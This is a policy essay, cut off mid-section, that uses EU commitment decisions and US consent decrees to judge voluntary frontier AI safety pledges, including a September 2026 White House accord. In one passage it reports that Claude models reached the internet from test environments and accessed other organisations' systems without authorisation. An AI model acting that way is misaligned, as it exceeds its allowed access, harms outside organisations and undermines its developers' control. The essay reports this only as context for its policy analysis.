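# What antitrust commitment decisions teach about relying on voluntary frontier AI safety pledges

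## What a competition commitment is and what AI companies have pledged

A competition commitment is a company's promise to change something about how it does business, made to a competition authority that is investigating it. If the authority accepts the offer, a formal decision makes the promise legally binding, and the case closes without any finding that the company broke the law. In the European Union, this is called a commitment decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer, has been able to issue such decisions since 2004.

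Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have also promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in extreme cases, not release them. Such a promise is a safety pledge when no law requires the company to make it. The most prominent recent one is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

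In both competition commitments and AI pledges, a firm that knows far more about its own business than any official helps write its own obligations, and outsiders must then decide how much to rely on them. The joint AI pledges go back only to July 2023, while competition authorities have two decades of cases in which companies kept, bent or broke their promises. Those cases are therefore worth studying to learn what makes companies keep negotiated promises, although a commitment decision is backed by a law and an enforcer, and an AI pledge usually has neither.

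### How a promise becomes binding in the EU

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, forbids two main kinds of conduct. Companies may not make agreements that restrict competition, such as a deal between rivals to charge the same price. A company may dominate its market but may not abuse that position, for instance by locking in customers so that smaller rivals cannot sell to them. In the EU, these rules are Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

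The Commission's power to accept commitments comes from Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the law that governs its antitrust investigations. EU officials explained how they use this power in a note for the OECD's *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016).

A company under investigation that would rather negotiate can approach the Commission at any point, though the Commission prefers to hear early. The Commission offers the company a "State of Play" meeting, where it presents its preliminary concerns and gives a timeframe for finishing the talks. The company can end the talks at any time, and the Commission can then normally go back to building its case.

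Once the Commission believes that the company is serious about offering effective commitments, it issues a preliminary assessment, which summarises the main facts and identifies the competition concerns. If it has already sent a statement of objections, which formally sets out the charges in an EU antitrust case, that document serves instead. Either document matters because it gives both sides a written account of the problem that the commitments must solve. The company then normally has one month to submit its commitments.

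Commitments can be behavioural (promises about how the company will act) or structural (promises to sell or transfer part of the business). Between 2004 and 2016, 74 per cent of all commitments were behavioural, and 26 per cent of decisions included a structural one. The French electricity company EDF gave a typical behavioural commitment in 2010. The Commission feared that EDF's long supply contracts with large industrial customers left rivals with too few buyers. EDF promised that, on average, about 65 per cent of the electricity under those contracts would return to the market each year, and that no new contract would bind a customer for more than five years.

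The Commission can refuse an offer. It checks whether the commitments adequately address its concerns, and it requires them to be unambiguous and self-executing, meaning that carrying them out must not depend on a third party that has made no commitment. It also rejects a bare promise to obey competition law in future, which the OECD note calls "useless, as the law applies anyway".

The Commission then runs a market test. It publishes a short summary of the case and the main content of the commitments in the EU's Official Journal, and gives rivals, customers and other interested parties at least a month to comment. It tells the company the substance of the replies, and the company may amend its offer. Some offers fail at this point. The officials conceded that fixing an unsuitable offer after a market test can take longer than pursuing a prohibition decision from the start.

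If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts the commitment decision. The decision makes the commitments binding on the company, often for a fixed period, and concludes that the Commission no longer has grounds for action. The Commission can review the decision if the facts behind it change materially. It publishes a non-confidential version on its website, and an interested third party who thinks the commitments are too weak has two months to challenge the decision before the EU's General Court. Companies and third parties brought six challenges to commitment decisions between 2004 and 2016. None had succeeded by 2016, though one was still pending.

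To check whether the company is complying, the Commission relies on the company's own reports, on other firms in the market to watch for breaches, and in most cases on a monitoring trustee, an independent person or firm that checks compliance and reports to the Commission. If the company breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover without having to prove that it violated competition law. Alternatively, it can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €5 billion for the fine or nearly €7 million a day for the daily penalty. The Commission may also reopen the investigation it had closed.

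### Prohibition decisions and consent decrees

The adversarial way to end such a case is a prohibition decision under Article 7 of the same regulation, in which the Commission finds that the company broke the law and orders it to stop. It can also impose behavioural or structural remedies of its own design and fine the company up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover. In a commitment decision, the Commission expresses only "concerns", so the company pays no fine for past conduct and its reputation suffers less.

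The lack of an infringement finding also matters outside the case. A prohibition decision binds national courts, so a customer who sues for damages has to prove only how much it lost and that the infringement caused the loss. After a commitment decision, the customer must also prove the infringement, because a national court may treat the decision as no more than one fact to take into account. If a company infringes again after a prohibition decision, the Commission raises its fine as a repeat offender. Other companies also tend to learn more from prohibition decisions, because the Commission explains its reasoning in greater detail and companies often appeal, which gives judges a chance to clarify the law.

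For these reasons the Commission uses commitments only in cases where it cares more about future behaviour than about punishment. It does not use them for cartels or where it intends to impose a fine. (Cartel members can "settle", but a cartel settlement is a prohibition decision with a 10 per cent discount on the fine.) Even with those exclusions, commitments became the usual way to finish a case. According to the OECD note, 35 of the 57 antitrust decisions outside cartels between 2004 and 2016 were commitment decisions.

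In the United States the nearest counterpart is the consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The Department of Justice typically files its complaint and the proposed settlement together. The Tunney Act of 1974 requires the department to publish the proposal with an explanation of the likely effect on competition, and gives the public 60 days to comment. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. As in Europe, the company normally admits nothing. The Federal Trade Commission, the other federal antitrust agency, issues consent orders itself and enforces them by asking a court for civil penalties.

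The main difference from the EU is that a judge controls a US consent decree. The Justice Department has to persuade the judge to accept it, and the court can hold a company that violates it in contempt. In the EU, the Commission itself investigates, negotiates, makes the promise binding and fines the company for breach, and a court gets involved only if somebody sues.

### The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024, and the companies' own frameworks

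On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments were meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023).

The companies made eight promises, some much more directly about safety than others. They would have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release for risks such as help with biological or cyber attacks. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need to copy it. They would also give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, publish accounts of what their models can and cannot do, and develop ways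 of marking AI-generated audio and images. The remaining two promises were to research social harms and to use AI against problems such as disease and climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation on substantially the same subjects came into force.

The list did not specify a level of danger at which a company would hold a model back. Sixteen companies from several countries tried to fill that gap with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) has three parts, on managing risk, accountability and transparency. Each company's main promise was to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep a model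 below them would not develop or deploy it at all. Each company also promised to assign roles and sufficient resources to this work.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the Seoul commitments would ensure transparency and accountability from the leading AI companies. Rama (2024) pointed out in *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* that the commitments carry no legal weight.

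The Seoul signatories also pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Three already existed: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024). Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, though xAI's was a draft.

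The frameworks use different terms but work in roughly the same way. For example, to address the risk that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, a company describes the level of help that would worry it, tests each new model for it, and applies stricter security and release controls to any model that reaches that level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so publication is no longer wholly voluntary, but companies still largely choose their own thresholds.

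Under the Article 9 procedure, a company drafts its own commitments, but in response to the Commission's written description of the problem. An AI company writing a safety framework drafts the terms, describes the problem itself, and then judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

### The September 2026 accord

By September 2026 the subject had become more urgent. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 29 September leaders of six companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Many news reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,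 because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The document has one page of promises and one of signatures.

The promises take the form of "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives their content closely:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and the alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
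2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

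The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but that they were committed to the steps either way.

Three of the accord's four layers exist to check or oversee the first. The first layer names areas to watch but sets no threshold, specifies no test and gives no point at which a company must stop. In that respect, the accord promises less than the Seoul commitments did two years earlier. It does add audit and board oversight, which the earlier joint pledges lacked.

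Its closest thing to a firm rule, the one about hacking, overlaps with laws that already forbid unauthorised access to computers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI that relies on such a law, over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission would not accept a promise that merely repeated the law. A promise to install controls goes further, but how much further depends on the controls.

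Trump signed, as did representatives of six companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman for his company, and Elon Musk for a company that some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. Both names refer to the same signatory. xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Coverage in September mostly used "xAI", while the White House wrote "SpaceX" in December. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 and 2024 commitments, are not among the six.

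Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball noted that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Those present also disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the text as a start, whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

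On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The head of an agency that negotiates antitrust consent orders now has a part in overseeing the accord, though as a member of a task force and without a case against any signatory. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, including model control and accountability (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

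The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed some, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The last commitment is softer, since the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

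Dates are an improvement because an outsider can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the order of the deadlines is odd, because the standards aren't due until a month later and the auditor may have little to audit against in January. The standards are internal, so each company writes its own. Stan also observed that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

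The accord named no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out the day after the signing. The Jerusalem Post's 4 December report mentions no appointments by any of the six companies, though they still had almost four weeks to make them.

Set beside a commitment decision, the accord looks like this:

| | EU commitment decision | September 2026 accord |
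|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | The company under investigation, in answer to the Commission's written concerns | The companies and the White House, in a joint text |
| Who comments before it takes effect | Rivals, customers and other interested parties, for at least a month | No public comment stage |
| Who checks | The Commission, with the help of company reports, other firms and in most cases a monitoring trustee | An internal team, an auditor that the company hires and a committee of its board |
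| What follows a breach | A fine of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover or a running penalty; the Commission may also reopen the case | No stated consequence |

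## Why companies offer commitments: the penalty they avoid

A company under investigation can refuse to negotiate, but it offers commitments to avoid what the Commission could otherwise do to it. Article 9 is written to make that threat credible. *The European Commission's discretion* (Cavicchi, 2011) points out that the Commission may accept commitments only when it already plans to order the company to stop breaking the law. By then it should have investigated enough to judge whether it could reach a prohibition decision.

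A prohibition decision can bring a fine, an imposed remedy and easier damages claims. Defending the case also costs money, win or lose.

A fine is one of the penalties a company can avoid by offering commitments. The European Commission is not supposed to accept commitments where it intends to impose a fine, but it can decide to impose one if the talks fail. Between 2012 and 2014, it negotiated with Google over how the company's search engine treated rival shopping services. The talks failed, and in 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

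### When an offer is worth making

Let C be what the commitments would cost the company, p the probability (in the company's own estimate) of an adverse decision, L the total cost of that decision, and F the cost of fighting the case. The company gains by offering commitments if

C < p × L + F

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A company with a turnover of €10 billion expects that an adverse decision would bring a fine of €600 million, a remedy costing €300 million, damages of €250 million and €50 million of harm to its reputation. L is therefore €1,200 million. Fighting the case would cost €40 million. If the company thinks it has an even chance of losing, it should accept any commitments that cost less than €640 million. The ceiling drops quickly as the case against it weakens:

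| Probability of an adverse decision | Most the company would accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | €640 million |
| 25% | €340 million |
| 10% | €160 million |
| 1% | €52 million |
| 0% | €40 million |

Even if the company were sure to win, it would concede something to end an investigation. If there is no investigation either, F disappears and the ceiling on what it would concede is zero. The company will then promise only what it already meant to do, or what benefits it in some other way, such as by earning goodwill.

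The ceiling is the most the company would give, and the company will try to settle for less. The Commission also has reasons to settle. If talks fail after a preliminary assessment, it must still draft a full statement of objections before it can prohibit anything, so it prefers to explore terms early. Cavicchi gives the example of Coca-Cola, which submitted its commitments on 19 October 2004, four days after the Commission adopted its preliminary assessment. The two sides had presumably done most of their bargaining before the assessment.

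### Alrosa: a company can promise more than the Commission could impose

In the example, the remedy the Commission could impose would cost the company €300 million. The company would accept commitments costing more than twice as much because they also spare it the fine, the damages and the legal bills. *Alrosa*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in June 2010, concerned whether the Commission may take advantage of that gap.

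De Beers, then the largest producer of rough diamonds, had agreed to buy up to $800 million of them a year from Alrosa, its Russian rival. The Commission worried that this would strengthen De Beers's hold on the market. The two companies jointly offered to cut the sales in stages to $275 million a year. After a poor market test, the Commission wanted the sales to end, and De Beers alone offered to stop buying from Alrosa from 2009. The Commission made that offer binding in 2006, and Alrosa, which had not agreed to it, sued.

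Alrosa won at first, in the lower EU court in 2007. Under the principle of proportionality, an authority may not demand more than its aim requires. The court held that this principle bound the Commission in much the same way whether it imposed a remedy or accepted one, and it considered a complete ban on the sales excessive.

The Court of Justice reversed that judgment. It agreed that proportionality applies to commitments, but in a weaker form. When the Commission imposes a remedy, it has to show that nothing less burdensome would end the infringement. To accept commitments, it only has to check that they meet its concerns and that the companies have not offered a milder solution that would also meet them adequately, without looking for one itself. The Court reasoned that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that their concessions may go beyond what a prohibition decision could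 require.

The Court also limited judges to checking whether the Commission's assessment was manifestly wrong. Cavicchi, who had worked in the Commission's competition department, concluded that protection against bad commitment decisions now depended more on the Commission's self-restraint than on the courts.

Critics of the judgment object that, even in a weak case, an authority can use the threat of a large fine to obtain terms that no court would let it impose. The invented company would still give up €160 million to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing. It would also be unlikely to challenge in court a deal it had chosen to make. Defenders usually reply that the company was free to refuse. That is a fair point about De Beers, but Alrosa lost the sales without having that choice.

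### Gasorba: a commitment does not buy immunity

Commitments do not fully protect the company either. In 2006 the Commission accepted commitments from Repsol, a Spanish oil company whose long exclusive contracts with service stations could keep rival fuel suppliers out. Repsol's commitments included letting many of the stations end their contracts early in return for a payment. Gasorba, which ran a Repsol station, later asked the Spanish courts to annul its own contract and award damages. The case reached Spain's Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the commitment decision barred the claim.

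The Court ruled in November 2017 that a national court may examine the same contracts and find that they broke the law, because a commitment decision leaves that question open. It added that national judges must take the Commission's preliminary assessment into account and treat it as an indication, or even as prima facie evidence, that the agreement restricted competition. This gives claimants rather more help than EU officials had suggested in their OECD note the year before.

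*Gasorba* therefore makes a commitment worth less to the company that offers it. Suppose the invented company still faces a 20 per cent chance of paying the €250 million in damages after signing. That adds an expected cost of €50 million, so the most expensive commitment it would accept at even odds falls from €640 million to €590 million. Claimants can still seek damages, but the Commission has slightly less to offer companies in return for commitments.

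### The laws that Congress might pass

A regulator can have formal proceedings to fall back on even when a company's promise isn't binding. Cavicchi cites an estimate that before 2004 the Commission closed about 90 per cent of its competition cases through informal settlements. It continued to use them afterwards, for instance when it closed a case against Apple after the company announced that it would charge the same prices for iTunes songs across Europe. Nobody could have enforced that announcement as a commitment, but Apple made it while formal proceedings were open against it.

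The AI companies that signed the September 2026 accord were not facing a comparable case that an agency offered to drop in return for their signatures. The main penalty they might hope to avoid is a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals in Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

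| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before any advanced model is released | Government safety standards, and power to block a release |
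| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Jacobs presented the bill as a way to ensure that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

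The fines for breaking such a law may be small. The June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would have to commit 5,000 violations to match the largest fine that the EU can impose for a single broken commitment. The power to block a model is a much bigger threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

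The probability is harder to judge, but the record up to the autumn was poor. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and the other two bills have none. All three will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

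Democrats will then control both houses, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects they could pass a bill despite an unenthusiastic response from the White House. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. A company deciding what to promise today therefore has good reason to discount a penalty that is uncertain and some way off.

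A more immediate fallback may already exist. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, companies already have to consider how the executive branch will respond when they want to release a model. That could prompt them to act sooner than a bill would, but it depends on the wishes of one administration.

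### The laws that Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic has signed every joint pledge since 2023 and has also proposed its own legislation. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

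The draft would have required outside evaluators to check the companies' models and to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Several safety advocates thought this was worse than no bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) noted that the court would have to weigh how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. He thought the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators would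 need no licence, and so would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Hashim did like parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and automated AI research. His main worry was that a weak federal law, passed while Congress was ready to act, would prevent a stronger one.

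Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the company's published policy ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices, and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which quotes the reply, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but still took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for a compromise he found unacceptable. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it. That wording is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which had argued that any override of state law should be "surgical".

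Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) outlined a considerably tougher law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also set speed limits on AI systems that build their successors and give the government power over the pace of frontier development. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can add to.

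The essay also shows how far a company will go without a law. Amodei suggests that a company should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait, which he calls experimental, is 14 days. This roughly fits the bargaining condition, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would delay them all.

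### Do pledges answer the threat of law, or head it off?

The threat of a law could lead companies to make stronger pledges, but they could also make those pledges to stop the law from passing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would cost a company $1 billion, and that a pledge would cut the law's chance of passing from 30 to 20 per cent. The pledge is then worth up to $100 million to the company. If the law had only a 5 per cent chance to begin with, even a pledge that removed the threat entirely would be worth at most $50 million. A stronger threat can therefore produce a better pledge, but in this simple model the company pays for the pledge only because it expects the pledge to make the law less likely.

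That conclusion may not always hold. A company that expects a law regardless may start early on the controls it will need. It may also benefit in ways unrelated to law. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals took more interest in a practice once candidates told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, though no bill in Congress had forced it to. Amodei describes the delay as expensive, so fear of legislation cannot fully explain what Anthropic does.

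The timing somewhat supports the idea that threats improve pledges. The accord's promise of outside auditors came two months after the FRONTIER Act proposed to require outside checks. The companies agreed to firm dates on 3 December, a month after the midterm elections and the same day Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. But the White House task force was pressing for progress on its own schedule, so the order of events proves little. The terms are more informative, because the companies accepted auditors, internal teams and board committees but no point at which they would have to stop. The bills would let the government decide when a company must stop, which could cost the company more than any of the other measures.

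The best evidence for the other reading is the leaked draft, because it would have blocked stricter state rules and made federal ones hard to use. But the draft comes from only one company and proposes a law, so it cannot show why six companies signed the accord. The accord's own text leaves open the possibility that its steps might one day become law.

If the signatories hoped to calm Congress, they have not succeeded so far. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that the June draft of the FRONTIER Act overrode state law so broadly that an otherwise promising bill would be harmful on balance. The July version was narrower, but it would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to Policy Gradients. By December, the revised act left stronger state laws alone, and two tougher proposals had joined it.

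One reason may be that a pledge covers only the companies that sign it, and Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the accord. Schiff (2026) had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were a promising idea, but that requiring them of every company would take legislation.

The next Congress will provide a better test of whether the threat of law strengthens pledges. If it does, we should see companies offer stricter terms in 2027, such as a stated level of danger at which they will hold a model back. If they instead start citing the accord as a reason to vote against the bills, that will suggest they made their pledges to head off legislation.

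## Writing promises that outsiders can check

If a company named the level of danger at which it would hold back a model, its promise would be stricter than any in the September 2026 accord. Outsiders could also tell more easily if the company broke it.

A commitment is checkable if someone outside the company can find out whether the company kept it. The text therefore has to specify who must act, what they must do, by when, what counts as success, and what evidence they must keep. EDF's 2010 commitment came close because it set a percentage of electricity to return to the market each year, and the contracts were the evidence. If EDF had instead promised to "give rivals a fair opportunity to supply large customers," EDF and the Commission could have argued for years about whether it was doing so, and neither could have proved the other wrong.

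One missing element can spoil a promise. Without a date, a company that has done nothing can say it is still working on it, and without a measure of success, almost any effort counts as keeping the promise. Evidence matters especially for AI because customers can't see companies train and test their models, whereas EDF's customers had copies of their own contracts.

Companies have little reason to write promises this precisely unless someone makes them, and officials may miss a loophole in a business they know only from outside. The EU therefore shows the draft to people who know the business and will be affected by the result.

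### How the market test works

In a market test, the Commission must publish a summary of the offer and allow at least a month for comments, under Article 27(4) of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002). According to an article on Mondaq, it also puts the full text of the offer on its website in the original language. The full text is important because loopholes rarely show up in a summary.

Any interested third party may reply, and the paragraph does not ask them to prove their interest first. (Outsiders who apply to be heard in the proceedings themselves must show a "sufficient interest".)

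The regulation lets the Commission decide what to do with the comments it receives. It does not have to answer each one or follow the majority. If the company then changes the nature or scope of its offer, the Commission normally runs a new market test, but it can accept smaller changes without one.

Outsiders also need the final wording to notice a breach later. The regulation requires the Commission to publish only the main content of a decision, but its practice is to publish a fuller version, according to the European Commission's *Publication of Commission decisions adopted under Regulation (EC) No 1/2003*.

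When the Commission imposes a remedy in a prohibition decision, it must hear the company and involve the complainants closely, but it does not have to market-test the remedy or publish it in draft. One plausible reason is that an imposed remedy must be proportionate to an infringement that the Commission has proved, and the company will fight it in court if it goes too far. A commitment, by contrast, comes out of a private negotiation that both sides want to finish, and the people whom a weak deal would hurt do not take part.

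National authorities vary more. In its recommendation on commitment procedures, the ECN, which links the Commission with its national counterparts, describes third-party involvement as only a "possible" step.

### Google's three offers

Google's search case shows how comments can affect an offer. In November 2010 the Commission began investigating whether Google's search engine favoured Google's own specialised services, such as price comparison, over those of rivals. In May 2012 Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, set out four concerns and invited Google to propose a solution. The hardest concern to settle was how Google displayed its own services.

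The Commission published Google's first offer on 25 April 2013. Google would label the links to its own specialised services, separate them from other results, and show clearly visible links to three rival services nearby. In commercially valuable categories, rivals would have to bid for those places. The Commission allowed a month for comments, then extended the deadline to 27 June. Rivals objected that users would overlook their links, that the labels might draw even more attention to Google's services, and that they would be paying Google for visibility. In July, Almunia asked Google for a better offer.

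Google's second offer, in October 2013, gave the rival links more space and let rivals add a logo and some text. The Commission asked the complainants and others who had responded to the first test for their views. They were still hostile, and in December Almunia rejected that offer too.

In February 2014 Google made its third offer, which was to show three rivals in a comparable way whenever it promoted one of its own specialised services. The offer also covered new services and new page designs. Almunia thought that was enough and planned no further market test, but he had to write to the complainants explaining why he intended to reject their complaints, and they could reply. In September 2014 he announced that some replies contained arguments he could not dismiss, and he asked Google for further changes. The talks failed, and Almunia left office that autumn. His successor, Margrethe Vestager,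 sent Google formal charges over price comparison in April 2015, and the prohibition decision followed on 27 June 2017.

The measure of success had become much easier to check. Anyone can search for a camera and see whether Google shows two sets of links in a comparable way, while people can disagree about whether a link is "clearly visible". But rivals would still have had to bid for many of the places, and they expected the bidding to use up their profits. It took people who knew the economics of price comparison to explain why the promise might be a bad one even though outsiders could check it.

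The complainants also stood to gain if the talks collapsed. The negotiations took more than two years, and Google's rivals got no remedy until 2017, so skeptics of market tests can reasonably cite this case. But the Court of Justice upheld the prohibition decision in September 2024, which suggests that the complainants were right about how serious the problem was. The ruling doesn't establish whether the third offer would have solved it.

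When the Commission imposed a remedy, it ordered Google to treat rival price comparison services equally within 90 days and let the company decide how. Google let rivals bid for places in its shopping boxes, although bidding was one of the things they had objected to in 2013. No rule required anyone to market-test that design.

### Apple's offer, before and after the comments

The Commission ended its case about mobile payments on the iPhone by accepting an offer from Apple. People pay with an iPhone in shops through its short-range radio chip, known as NFC, and Apple let only its own service, Apple Pay, use the chip for that purpose. The Commission sent Apple formal charges in May 2022. Apple offered to open the chip to rival payment apps in Europe free of charge, and the Commission published the offer on 19 January 2024 for a month of comments. On 11 July 2024 it made an amended version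 binding for ten years.

| Subject | Offer of January 2024 | What Apple added or changed by July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where rival apps can pay | Ordinary payment terminals in shops | Also phones and other devices that merchants use as terminals |
| Who can have access | Developers with a payment licence, or a contract with a company that has one | Apple dropped this requirement, and let developers build apps in advance for other wallet companies |
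| Choosing a default app | Users can make a rival app their default | Developers can also prompt users to do so and send them straight to the right settings page |
| Technical standards | Access through a set of software tools that Apple provides | Apple must also update those tools as the industry standards behind Apple Pay change |
| Other uses of the chip | No explicit assurance | Apple acknowledges that an app may combine payments with other uses |
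| Disputes | A procedure for settling them | Shorter deadlines |

Several of these changes address ways Apple could have kept its word and still left rivals badly off. Apple could have opened the chip in 2024 and then let rivals' tools go out of date while Apple Pay improved, or allowed users to change their default app but left the setting where few would find it. A payments company would think of both problems quickly because it would suffer from them.

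Comments on proposed commitments can also change the figures in them. Microsoft had offered to sell its office software for less without Teams, its messaging and video-call program. Customers can check this price gap on a price list. After a market test that began in May 2025, Microsoft widened the gap for some versions by 50 per cent, and the Commission accepted the commitments that September.

### The AI pledges against the same standard

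The joint AI pledges went through no comparable test. Mascellino reported that Trump published the accord, already signed, on Truth Social, his social media platform. According to Stan, the deadlines of 3 December appeared on a White House account on X. The companies had agreed the wording before most outsiders could point out a gap.

Three of the promises show how much the texts differ when we look for the five elements:

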